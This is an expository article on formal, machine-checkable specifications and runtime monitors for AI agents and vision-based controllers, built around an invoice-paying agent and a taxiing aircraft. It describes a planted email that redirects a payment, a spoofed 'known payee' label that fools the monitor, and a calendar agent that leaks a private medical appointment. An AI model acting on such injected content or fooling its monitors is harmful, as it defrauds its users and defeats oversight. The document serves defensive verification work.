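# Choosing the abstraction level of machine-checkable specifications for AI behaviour

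## What a machine-checkable specification is made of

A machine-checkable specification is a formal statement of which of an agent's behaviours are acceptable, written so that a program can check whether a given behaviour meets it. The agent may be a language model that calls software tools, a robot, or a vehicle that a neural network helps to steer. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically. Amir Pnueli proposed a logic of time for this in 1977, and most of the specifications discussed here descend from it.

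A specification describes the world in a limited vocabulary. Its writers choose the abstraction level, which is how much detail that vocabulary keeps. A coarse vocabulary makes checks fast, but the rule may forbid harmless behaviour or omit a harm. Checking a more detailed specification may require more computing time or knowledge than anyone has. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), an essay on applying programming-language methods to AI agents, divides an agent specification into an abstract model of what the agent does, a set of basic predicates from the domain, and a logic that combines them.

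Two agents will serve as examples. The first is a language model that pays a company's invoices, with access to a mailbox, a bank's transaction history and a payment function. This example is based on two banking runs compared in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026). The second agent keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway, using a camera and a neural network called TaxiNet. Boeing developed this experimental system, and *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) presents a formal model of it.

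### States, events and traces

A state is a snapshot of a system at one moment, and an event is something that happens. States suit the aircraft, whose position Păsăreanu and colleagues describe with two numbers: the cross-track error (cte), its distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error (he), its angle to that line in degrees. Events suit the paying agent because it affects the outside world only when it calls a tool.

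A trace is the recorded sequence of states or events in one run. For a tool-using agent, Kekatos and colleagues include the user's messages, the model's messages, the tool calls and the tool results, but not the model's internal reasoning. An ordinary run of the paying agent has three calls: `read_inbox`, `get_transactions`, `send_money`. The inbox holds a supplier's invoice, the transaction history shows earlier dealings with that supplier's account, and the money goes to that account. An attacked run has the same three calls in the same order, but the inbox holds a planted message asking for money, and the payment goes to an account number that appears only in that message. A checker can distinguish the two runs if the trace includes the calls' arguments and results, but not if it records only function names.

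*Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) uses the word "alphabet" for the set of events that a specification's writers choose to observe. It treats this choice as part of writing the specification, because the alphabet limits which properties anyone can state afterwards. What counts as one step also matters. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), only the agent's own actions advance the trace, so "next" means the next action, not the next message. A tool's result is added to the record of its call once the tool returns, so a rule meant to stop a payment cannot depend on that payment's result. A trace shows the order of events, but it shows duration only if its entries have timestamps.

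### Predicates and the labelling function

A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about a state or an event. For the aircraft, "cte is at most 8 metres" is a predicate. For the paying agent, *transfer(p)* is true of an event that sends money to payee *p*, and *known_payee(p)* is true of an event that shows *p* as a sender or recipient in the account data.

Something has to decide which predicates hold, and that something is the labelling function. *Reward Machines* (2020), a paper on reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward), gives the usual definition:

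$$L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$$

The function *L* takes a state, an action and the resulting state, and returns the subset of the predicates $\mathcal{P}$ that are true of that step. The definition does not specify how *L* is implemented, so *L* may be a line of code that compares two account numbers or a neural network that reads an image. In *MENTOR* (2026), a system that screens an agent's tool calls, a language model turns the text of the task and of some tool outputs into labelled events that formulas can refer to.

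Textbook treatments assume that the labels are correct. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by calling the labelling function "perfect", and adds an independent requirement that the labels preserve enough of the history to determine the outcome. Accurate labels can still be too few to meet this second requirement. If a harmful run and a harmless one receive the same labels at every step, no formula over those labels can distinguish them.

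### Joining predicates over time

A formula joins predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "implies" (→), and places them in time with temporal operators.

"Always" (□) requires a statement to hold at every step from now on, as in "the aircraft is always on the taxiway". "Eventually" (◇) requires it to hold now or at some later step, as in "the aircraft eventually reaches the gate". "Once in the past" (◆) requires it to hold now or at some earlier step, as in "the user has approved this payment".

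The safety rule for the aircraft is that it never leaves the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues take this to mean that it stays within 8 metres of the centre line:

$$\Box\,(|\mathit{cte}| \le 8)$$

The same requirement can be written as "It is never the case that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway." Bartocci and colleagues would call these two specifications of one property, because they define a property as a set of traces and a specification as a text that picks out that set. Changing the number in the formula can change the property as much as changing the operator. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), also about TaxiNet, uses a limit of 1.5 metres because Boeing's requirement there was to track the centre line closely. An aircraft 3 metres from the centre line violates that limit but satisfies the earlier one.

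The safety rule for the paying agent is that it transfers money only to a payee already present in the account data:

$$\Box\,\forall p\,\bigl(\mathit{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\mathit{known\_payee}(p)\bigr)$$

The formula means that at every step, and for every payee *p*, if the current event transfers money to *p*, then that event or an earlier one showed *p* as a known payee. Kekatos and colleagues give their checking tool the formula for a violation, which is a transfer to *p* with no *known_payee(p)* so far. Because "once" includes the present step, the labelling function must not derive *known_payee* from the transfer request itself. Otherwise, every transfer would satisfy the rule merely by naming its recipient.

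### Three ways of checking

Model checking happens before deployment and covers every run that a model allows. Grumberg's *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* describes a procedure that takes a finite model and a formula and answers either yes, or no with a counterexample, which is a path through the model that breaks the formula. The model consists of a set of states, the initial states, a relation that gives the possible next states, and a labelling function. For the aircraft, someone must therefore supply the possible positions, the effect of each steering command, the controller's response to each position estimate, and how estimates relate to true positions. For the paying agent, someone would need to describe every call that the language model might make after every email that might arrive.

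A persistent difficulty is the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 states, and forty give more than a trillion. Engineers reduce this number with an abstraction function, which maps many detailed states to one abstract state.

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. It can work offline, on stored traces, or online, as the trace grows. A monitor needs only the trace and the labels, not a model of the system, so it can be used on systems whose internal workings nobody can describe. However, it covers only the runs that take place.

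Leucker and Schallhart use three verdicts for a trace that is still growing: "true" if every continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. While the trace can still grow, "the aircraft is always on the taxiway" can become false but not true, and "the aircraft eventually reaches the gate" can become true but not false. "Every invoice is eventually paid" stays inconclusive, because any unpaid invoice may still be paid and another may still arrive. A thirty-day deadline would let a monitor report violations, if the trace includes dates.

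Rules about the past are convenient to monitor. Havelund and Roşu observe in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* that "once φ" holds now if φ holds now or if "once φ" held one step ago. A monitor can therefore store one bit, recording whether "once φ" has held, and discard the rest of the trace. The payee rule needs one such bit for each payee, so the memory required grows with the number of payees but not with the length of the run.

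A shield is a monitor that also blocks actions that would violate the specification. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two places to put one. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Either way, the shield must control the action before it takes effect.

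How much else a shield needs depends on how long after an action the harm occurs. In the payment rule, the forbidden event is the transfer itself, so the shield can add the pending call to the trace, evaluate the formula and refuse the call if it would break the rule. The aircraft still satisfies its rule at 7 metres, but it may be pointing so far outward that no steering command will keep it within 8. The shield therefore has to know which states have a safe continuation, which requires a model of the environment. Könighofer and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent picks actions and chance picks the next state with known probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes the need for such a model as the method's main drawback. However, the shield needs no access to the internals of the learning algorithm. Its guarantee does not cover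 anything relevant to safety that the model omits.

### Checkable and faithful

A specification is checkable if an available tool can determine whether an agent violates it, using only the time and information the tool has. It is faithful if it forbids exactly the behaviour its authors meant to forbid. A specification can have either quality without the other.

What the company wants from its paying agent is that it pays only what the company owes. With a predicate *owed(p, a)*, for "the company owes payee *p* the amount *a*", that intention takes one line:

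$$\Box\,\forall p,a\,\bigl(\mathit{transfer}(p,a) \rightarrow \mathit{owed}(p,a)\bigr)$$

The formula captures the intention about as well as a formula can, but no tool can decide whether it holds. The mailbox and the transaction history don't establish what the company owes, since an invoice shows only what its sender claims. A lookup can instantly check the known-payee rule, but that rule blocks some legitimate payments and allows some wrong ones. It blocks payment of a new supplier's first invoice even if the debt is real, yet it lets the agent pay an old supplier ten times the invoiced sum or pay the same invoice twice.

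There are positions in between. Kekatos and colleagues propose tying an approval to the exact payee and amount, which for this agent gives:

$$\Box\,\forall p,a\,\bigl(\mathit{transfer}(p,a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\mathit{approved}(p,a)\bigr)$$

If people approve transfers carefully, this rule allows the payment to the new supplier and blocks the inflated sum. It doesn't block the double payment, because "once" only requires that an approval happened earlier, so one approval covers any number of identical transfers after it. The rule also assumes that a person has a chance to approve each transfer. If an agent works from a single instruction to the end without returning to its user, every transfer it makes is a violation. Each change that brings the rule closer to what the company intends adds a predicate that somebody has to record or judge.

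Whether a specification can be checked depends on where it is checked as well as on the formula. In a simulator, which stores the aircraft's true position, $\Box(|\mathit{cte}| \le 8)$ is trivial to check. On a real taxiway, a monitor that has only the camera can check only whether the *estimated* position stayed within 8 metres of the centreline.

### Three faults

A specification can fail because its vocabulary has no term for the harm. Barke and Murali imagine a specification whose only events are reading and sending email. The agent reads a message, leaks a password and sends a proper reply, which satisfies the rule about replies. Similarly, if the vocabulary has no term for uploading, an agent that pays the right supplier and then uploads the bank statement to a public site produces exactly the same labels as an honest run. Improving the monitor will not help. Whoever writes the specification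 must either add the missing term or forbid everything unlisted. The second option requires the trace to show at least that something unlisted occurred.

An abstract model can also raise a false alarm. Suppose a model divides the taxiway into "centre" (up to 4 metres out), "edge" (4 to 8) and "off". The controller can recover from anywhere within 7 metres, but beyond that the ground slopes and the aircraft may slide off. In practice the aircraft never gets past 6 metres, so the real system is safe. But because "edge" includes positions beyond 7 metres, the model must allow a step from "edge" to "off", and the model checker will report the path centre, edge, off. This path is a spurious counterexample, a violation that the real system cannot produce. Such a model is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. An "always" rule that holds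 in the model therefore holds in the real system, but, as Grumberg notes, a failure in the model permits no conclusion about the real system.

This fault affects model checking, and it also makes shields computed from coarse models block safe actions. It does not affect a monitor that only reads a trace. When the known-payee monitor reports the new supplier's invoice, the transfer did take place, but the rule does not faithfully express the intended requirement.

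The remaining fault is a grounding failure, in which the labelling function labels a predicate true when it is false, or the reverse. The aircraft may be 9 metres out while the network's estimate is 7. With the paying agent, an attacker can cause this fault deliberately. If the labelling function treats any name in something formatted like an account record as a known payee, the attacker can make their own account "known" by planting one line in that format in an email. The monitor still evaluates the unchanged formula correctly, but on a false label. Some predicates have no settled right answer. Barke and Murali give the example of a "busy intersection", whose meaning differs between rush hour and two in the morning.

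A monitor can miss a theft because the trace never recorded the payee or because the labelling function misjudged the payee, and the missed theft alone doesn't show which happened. Recording more detail fixes the first problem, but if the labelling function already makes errors, each added predicate is another it can get wrong.

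## Choosing the events and predicates

### From a harm to a vocabulary

Choosing the vocabulary starts with the harm, because the harm determines which details a specification needs. Safety engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises this method as moving from losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, then to the constraints that prevent them.

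Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to agents that call tools. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change events and send emails. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, though nobody has attacked it, mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

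To anticipate such a case, Doshi and colleagues list the people the agent affects and what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the other attendees value timely notice. They invert each value to get a loss, look for behaviour that could cause it, decide which losses matter enough to address, and write a requirement for each of those. They write the formal specifications last. For timely notice, the agent must send one email to every attendee directly after each change to an event. Checking this rule requires only the names and recipients of the calls. For privacy, no email may contain data that its recipient isn't entitled to see. Checking that rule also requires a predicate that specifies which data is private and to whom.

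Once the writers have named the harm, they can pair a harmful run with a similar harmless run and list the differences. A vocabulary is detailed enough if it preserves at least one difference in every pair. The coarsest vocabulary that does this is usually best, since each extra predicate adds work for the checker and another label that may be wrong. As Barke and Murali note, two agents that look the same in a given event vocabulary satisfy the same properties, so if the two runs in a pair look the same, the writers can tell that the vocabulary is inadequate before they write a formula.

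In the two banking runs, function names fail the test, but the payee's account number passes when combined with whether it appeared in the transaction history. The emails also differ in sender and wording, but the rule doesn't need those details. A new pair of runs may require a new term. Suppose the agent pays a single invoice twice in one run, and in another it pays two monthly invoices for the same amount to the same supplier. An invoice number distinguishes these runs, but payee and amount do not.

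For the aircraft, a monitor that reports departures from the taxiway needs only the cross-track error. A model that predicts departures also needs the heading error, because where an aircraft 7 metres from the centreline goes next depends on whether it points inward or outward. If the model treats these two cases as the same state, it will report a violation that the inward-pointing aircraft cannot produce.

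### Four levels of description

The same agent can have rules at very different levels of abstraction. The rules below are illustrations, one per level for each of the two running examples.

| Level | Taxiing aircraft | Paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | A change of up to 1/255 in any pixel moves the position estimate by at most 10 cm | Swapping one word of an email for a synonym never changes the payee |
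| Measured quantities | The cross-track error is at most 8 metres | Payments in one day total at most €10,000 |
| Discrete events | The aircraft stops within five seconds of a stop instruction | Every transfer follows an approval of that payee and amount |
| Concepts in natural language | The aircraft slows down when the taxiway is busy | The agent does not pay suspicious invoices |

**Raw inputs.** Tools can sometimes prove rules about pixels. The usual one is local robustness, which Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, write as:

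$$d(x^*, x) \le \varepsilon \;\rightarrow\; f(x^*) = f(x)$$

Here *f* is an image classifier, $x^*$ is one particular image, and *d* measures the distance between images. The rule requires every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x^*$ to get the same answer as $x^*$. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for checking such rules on a network with 138 million parameters, for changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. For this reason, the competition's vision-transformer benchmark uses networks cut to two or three layers, which are far smaller than the language model in the paying agent.

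A robust network can still be wrong, for example if it estimates 7 metres when the aircraft is 9 metres out and gives the same estimate for every similar image. The rule also covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so a proof for a sunny taxiway does not extend to a wet one.

A rule about position and heading is closer to the harm than a rule about pixels, but a camera-based controller takes neither position nor heading as input. One benchmark in the 2026 competition makes such a rule checkable for a taxiing aircraft by placing an image generator in front of the controller. The combined network takes the cross-track position, the heading error and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. It generates an image from them and computes a steering output. The tools must show that this output stays within a margin of a linear function of the inputs. Any proof covers only the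 images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others.

For the paying agent, the quantities are amounts of money and dates, which a program can compute exactly. Barke and Murali give the example of a shopping agent whose purchases each satisfy the user but together exceed the budget. A program that keeps a running total can detect this overspending, but not a €500 theft on a day when the agent would otherwise have paid a €500 bill, because the total would be the same.

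**Discrete events.** Tool calls are the natural events for the paying agent because the software interface already records them in a form that a program can compare. Many existing safeguards use only part of what this level offers. Several that Kekatos and colleagues describe judge one pending call at a time, so they can't check conditions on earlier calls, such as a prior approval. For the aircraft, someone has to decide when continuous motion counts as an event. If the only event is "left the taxiway", an aircraft that drifts 7.9 metres from the centre line produces the same trace as one that stays on it.

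A predicate can be a concept in natural language, such as "suspicious invoice", which is closer to what the company means than any list of account numbers. But it is hard to decide when such a predicate holds. Barke and Murali describe two current methods. A language model can judge the trace directly, or it can write a short program that judges it. People can read and test the program, but it fixes the predicate's meaning in advance. A model that judges each case can take context into account, but its answers may be less consistent. Barke and Murali write that language models have made predicates "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust", so the accuracy of each predicate has to be measured separately.

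Natural-language predicates also have logical relations that a checker can't enforce unless someone writes them down. For example, "rotten" food is not "safe to eat", but without a rule saying so, a checker will accept a trace in which both hold. Barke and Murali suggest giving a context-dependent predicate such as "busy intersection" a probability instead of a fixed truth value, or defining it by rules that new evidence can overturn. They know of no general framework that combines these forms of reasoning for predicates evaluated by fallible models.

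### Why "pedestrian" has no definition in pixels

Researchers on self-driving cars met the vocabulary problem well before tool-using agents existed. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines how the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, applies to learned components. The standard assumes that engineers specify each component completely and then verify the implementation against that specification. Nobody can completely specify a component that recognises pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules capture such human categories only partly, and that people also need examples. A set of training images can't replace the specification, because the set is finite and a specification covers every possible input. They estimate that only about half of the standard's verification and testing methods remain usable without a specification,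 even if engineers can interpret how the component works internally.

Partial rules are possible. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is very probably a pedestrian. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a person in a wheelchair does not meet it. Being less than eight feet tall is necessary but not sufficient, since a dog also meets it. Neither condition can be checked on an image, because "leg" and "torso", like "pedestrian", have no definition in pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, since the formula defines one unspecifiable concept using others.

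Xie and colleagues make the same point about stop signs. A pixel-level rule would have to capture every position, shape and orientation in which a stop sign can appear. Anyone who could write that rule could program the detector directly and would not need machine learning.

Engineers can state how a classifier's answer should behave when the image changes without defining the concept it detects. For example, a classifier that finds a pedestrian should still find one after the whole image shifts one pixel to the right. Such rules are useful and checkable, but a classifier that never reports a pedestrian satisfies them all.

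### Rules that avoid the pixel definition

**Stating the rule for the whole system.** Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a formal specification of the learned component may be unnecessary. Engineers should specify what the vehicle does, and "keeps a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write:

$$\Box\,\bigl(\mathit{dist}(\text{vehicle}, \text{object}) > \Delta\bigr)$$

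The formula mentions neither images nor the network. The 8-metre rule for the aircraft is of the same kind.

A system-level rule also shows which errors matter. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that relies on a neural network to detect obstacles. The analysis found several images that the network misclassified. One misclassification was of no concern for the braking system and another was a real hazard, but a rule about the network alone would count both as errors.

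Salay and Czarnecki reach a similar result by replacing a hard predicate with an easier, stricter one. If the car must avoid every object, the part of the software responsible for safety no longer has to distinguish pedestrians from other objects, and engineers may be able to program it conventionally. A learned pedestrian detector can still run alongside it to help with planning, because pedestrians move less predictably than most objects.

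Checking a system-level rule requires a model of everything outside the perception component, including the vehicle, the road and the other traffic. Seshia and colleagues warn that a loose model of rush-hour traffic would probably produce too many false alarms to be useful. The toolkit *VERIFAI* (2019) put their approach into practice by running the perception component inside a simulated system and checking the system-level rule there. Simulation can reveal violations, but only in the scenes that someone generates. Testing the component separately still requires some specification of it, though Seshia and colleagues think an approximate one, inferred from its behaviour, could be enough.

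*Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) treats a neural network's outputs as events and ignores its internal structure. One of its formulas requires a car to stop within 0.3 seconds after the network identifies a stop sign with a probability of at least 0.9. A monitor can check this while the car is in traffic, because the car's computer records everything the formula refers to. However, if the network misses the sign, no event occurs, so the car satisfies the formula even if it doesn't stop.

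Another of their formulas closes that gap by requiring the network to report, for every real pedestrian within a given range, a pedestrian at nearly the same position. But like the aircraft's true position, a "real pedestrian" is known only in a simulator or a labelled dataset, not to a car on the road. Because their language includes data such as positions and times, Bensalem and colleagues also give up comprehensive automatic verification and rely on testing and monitoring, which provide weaker assurance.

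**Learning the predicate.** If no one can write a definition of "the road bends strongly to the right", a classifier can learn one from labelled images. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried this on an Audi network that takes camera images and suggests where the car should go next. Their classifier takes the values of neurons close to the Audi network's output instead of the image itself. A verification tool then searches for any combination of those values at which the classifier outputs "bends right" and the network suggests steering far left. The search is feasible because it can skip all the earlier layers. To exclude combinations that no real road would produce, Cheng and colleagues allowed only values within the range observed on training data. A proof that no such combination exists therefore holds only while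 a monitor confirms that the values stay in that range.

They proved that the network never suggests steering far left on such a road. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead, and suspected that a limitation of the network itself was the reason. The method failed earlier for some predicates. A classifier for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the network discards information that its output does not need. The predicates available near the output are therefore limited to information the network has kept.

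The classifier's errors also weaken the guarantee, because the proof does not cover images in which the classifier misses a right-hand bend. If such images occur with probability γ, Cheng and colleagues claim the guarantee only with probability 1 − γ, and only if the network behaves safely on every such image in the training set.

Xie and colleagues took the idea further with what they call specification networks. A separate network *g* learns to recognise stop signs from the image, and the rule for the driving network *f* becomes:

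$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}$$

A proof of this rule shows that the two networks agree, but the car could still fail to brake at a stop sign if both overlook it, for example because it is behind a branch. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training *g* on different data and preferably giving it a different architecture. Their experiments were small, with images of at most 28 by 28 pixels and hidden layers of at most 35 neurons. On handwritten digits, the tool found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. On traffic signs, all the networks satisfied a simplified version of the rule above, which they attribute to the low resolution of the images.

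Later work replaced purpose-built classifiers with general models. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a specification language whose terms are concepts that people understand. They evaluated these concepts by mapping the internal representations of a vision network to those of a model trained on images with captions. They still aimed at formal verification, but a year later *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) used similar predicates for statistical analysis and runtime monitoring. This approach gives weaker assurance in exchange for a richer vocabulary, as does that of Bensalem and colleagues.

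Progress on proofs has come partly from file formats. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), a paper on a verification tool, criticized research for still concentrating on local robustness and noted that the standard format for properties, VNN-LIB, could not express a property of several networks. The rule with *f* and *g* is such a property. The 2026 competition introduced version 2.0, which accepts several networks in one specification. Ladner and colleagues report that tools handled most of the benchmarks in the new format and fell back on the old one for constructs they did not support. The new format removes an obstacle to stating rules with learned predicates, but proofs about large networks remain as hard as before.

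### Event logs and state models

Specifications for tool-using agents can often describe either events or states, and Barke and Murali favour neither. State descriptions suit rules about what must hold at any moment, such as which files an agent may open or how many sub-agents may exist at once, and mature tools support them. But some agents have no single state that anyone could usefully describe. Barke and Murali give the example of a coding agent whose sub-agents reorganise a repository in varying orders, which makes it hard to find a condition that holds at every intermediate point. It is easier to write rules about a log to which the agents commit their changes in an order consistent with which functions call which.

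A monitor can often compute a state from events, and the result may be simpler than a rule about the events themselves. A counter, for example, repairs the paying agent's approval rule, which allowed double payments. Each approval of payee *p* and amount *a* adds one to *unused(p, a)*, each matching transfer subtracts one, and the rule becomes:

$$\Box\,\forall p,a\,\bigl(\mathit{unused}(p,a) \ge 0\bigr)$$

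Event logs have a subtler problem when the events are not simply tool calls. Barke and Murali consider a rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. A parent agent acquires a file and delegates work on it to a sub-agent. Depending on when the log records the parent's release, the same run can yield either of these traces:

1. parent acquires, parent releases, sub-agent acquires, sub-agent releases
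2. parent acquires, sub-agent acquires, sub-agent releases, parent releases

Trace 1 satisfies the rule and trace 2 violates it. The run doesn't show which trace is right, because "release" was never defined for a delegation. Barke and Murali conclude that the mapping from real runs to abstract traces needs its own careful definition. That definition should depend on the harm the rule is meant to prevent. If the harm is two agents writing to the file at once, delegation should count as a release if the parent cannot write while it waits, but not if it still can.

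### Permitting or forbidding by default

A vocabulary will omit some harms, however carefully its writers choose it. Barke and Murali's email agent could leak a password because its specification permitted whatever it did not mention. They suggest reversing the default, so that the agent may do only what the specification lists. In one version, the agent has "capability permissions" for certain classes of action, here reading and answering email, and a monitor flags anything else.

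Omissions from a specification are easier to discover when the default is to forbid. If the writers forget a harmless action, it gets blocked, and a user who needed it will probably complain. When the default is to permit, a harmful action they forgot goes through and may remain unnoticed. For dangerous tools, this difference is a strong argument for forbidding by default.

But forbidding unlisted actions does not prevent harm done through listed ones. If the email agent puts the password in the reply itself, it has used only its listed actions of reading and answering email. The calendar agent's disclosure also used a listed action, since sending emails was part of its job. Restricting the set of tools, as the Progent system does, leaves the same gap. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites STAC, a collection of attacks on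 agents, as a direct demonstration that such safeguards are insufficient. STAC contains 483 recorded chains in which harmless-looking calls prepare a harmful last step. Neither default makes an agent do what it should, such as notifying the attendees of a moved meeting.

Doshi and colleagues therefore combine four kinds of rule. A blocklist denies unacceptable flows of data or sequences of calls, and a "mustlist" requires certain ones. An allowlist lets safe ones proceed without asking the user, who has to confirm ambiguous or high-stakes ones. They built a small formal model of the calendar agent and searched all its runs up to a fixed length. The search quickly found a leak of private data without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants. The model takes the privacy labels as given, but in practice a tool's supplier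 or somebody else has to provide them correctly.

People who receive too many confirmation requests stop reading them, so it is hard to soften a strict default by asking for confirmation. A default that forbids any action not explicitly allowed is therefore practical mainly for agents with a narrow task, whose legitimate actions fit on a short list. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to such agents because the safety requirements of a general-purpose agent are difficult to state.

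A specification for a camera-guided vehicle can't list every permitted image, but it can treat unfamiliar ones as suspect. Cheng and colleagues require a monitor that warns when a neuron's value leaves the range observed in training. The monitor can do this without identifying what is unusual about the scene, but it will also warn about scenes that are new but harmless.

The default can differ between actions. Barke and Murali distinguish violations that an agent can repair, such as relying on stale data, from those it cannot, such as sending an email or submitting an order. Forbidding by default is most useful for irreversible actions. The paying agent could be allowed to search its mailbox by default, while `send_money` stays blocked unless a listed condition allows the transfer.

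## Turning a written rule into a formula and testing the formula

### From prose to quantifiers

Once a specification's writers have a vocabulary, they can express written rules in it. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which language-model agents serve simulated customers, includes an airline's policy for changing and cancelling bookings. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, quotes the policy's rule that after a passenger has flown any part of a trip, "the agent cannot help and transfer is needed", meaning a transfer to a human.

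He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present a system that holds agents to such policies. They shorten this rule to "check flown status before cancelling" and formalise it, in slightly simplified notation, as:

$$\forall c:\mathit{cancel}.\;\exists d:\mathit{no\_flown}.\;\; d \prec c \;\wedge\; d.\mathit{rid} = c.\mathit{rid} \;\wedge\; d.\mathit{result} = \mathit{true}$$

- $\forall c:\mathit{cancel}$ applies the rule to every call *c* to the cancellation tool.
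- $\exists d:\mathit{no\_flown}$ requires at least one call *d* to a tool that checks that the passenger has flown no part of the trip.
- $d \prec c$ places the check before the cancellation.
- $d.\mathit{rid} = c.\mathit{rid}$ requires both calls to concern the same reservation number.
- $d.\mathit{result} = \mathit{true}$ requires the check to have found no flown flights.

Like the known-payee rule, the formula has a trigger in the present and a condition that must have held earlier. In the version that Soteria enforces, the check takes a list of flights instead of a reservation number. To prevent an agent from checking one trip and cancelling another, that version also requires an earlier lookup of the reservation, and the flights in the check must be the ones the lookup returned.

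The policy depends on whether the passenger has flown, but the formula covers only whether the agent called a tool and what the tool returned. An agent violates the formula if it reads the departure dates in a reservation, correctly concludes that the trip has not begun, and cancels without calling the tool. The formula also doesn't limit how old the check can be, so it holds even if the agent checks in the morning, the first flight leaves at noon, and the agent cancels at one o'clock. This cannot happen in the benchmark, whose policy fixes the current time, but it could at a real airline. The formula leaves out the transfer as well, so an agent that finds a flown flight can end the conversation and still satisfy the formula.

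### How language models mistranslate rules

Language models can draft such formulas quickly, but many of the drafts are wrong. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this for signal temporal logic, which adds numerical signals and time limits to the operators "always" and "eventually". Its benchmark contains 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese. For each one, a template fixed the formula, and a language model then described it as an engineer might. The system being tested has to recover the formula from the description. In 73% of cases this takes some calculation, such as converting feet to metres.

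On the English requirements, GPT-5.4 recovered the exact formula 22% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 26%. A model with only four billion parameters, which Ye and colleagues trained for the task, reached 51%. Exact matching rejects formulas that have the right meaning but are written differently. When people instead judged the meaning of 100 English outputs from each system, Claude Opus 4.7 and the trained model both scored 53%, so almost half of their formulas were still wrong. Newer models may do better.

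Ye and colleagues sorted 75 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers into categories that can overlap. The most common error, in 30 of them, was an invented temporal operator. For example, one requirement applies if the current "surges past" 75 amperes, and its trigger should be the plain condition *current > 75*. GPT-5.4 wrote *rise(current > 75)*, which is true only at the step where the current crosses the threshold. If the current is already at 80 amperes when recording starts and stays there, the trigger never occurs, so the requirement never applies.

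Another 26 answers contained a wrong number or unit. Ordinary code can handle numbers and units, so the trained model calls small programs that convert units, parse durations and do arithmetic. *NOMOS* similarly uses a fixed procedure, rather than the language model, to turn permissions into prohibitions. The airline policy lists the grounds on which a flight "can be cancelled", so the check has to block a cancellation when none of them holds.

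The remaining category, also with 26 answers, was ambiguous signal names. A model might write *rotational_speed* where the benchmark has *rpm*. A human reader would accept that, but a monitor would not find *rotational_speed* in a log that has only *rpm*.

The trained model made a subtler mistake with an antenna. During a 120-second manoeuvre, the antenna's pitch must stay under 1.2 degrees, and whenever it exceeds 0.8 degrees it must fall below 0.5 within 15 seconds. The correct formula puts both requirements inside "always":

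$$\Box_{[0,120]}\bigl(\mathit{pitch}<1.2 \;\wedge\; (\mathit{pitch}>0.8 \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,15]}\,\mathit{pitch}<0.5)\bigr)$$

The model closed the bracket too early:

$$\Box_{[0,120]}(\mathit{pitch}<1.2) \;\wedge\; (\mathit{pitch}>0.8 \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,15]}\,\mathit{pitch}<0.5)$$

In this version, the recovery requirement applies only at the first moment. An antenna that starts at 0 degrees, rises to 1 degree and stays there satisfies the formula but breaks the rule.

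The benchmark's reference answers contain mistakes too. One requirement is that a robot's gripper stay within 5 centimetres of a target, but the reference formula allows only 5 millimetres along each axis. Ye and colleagues describe their system as a drafting assistant and say that experts should review its output.

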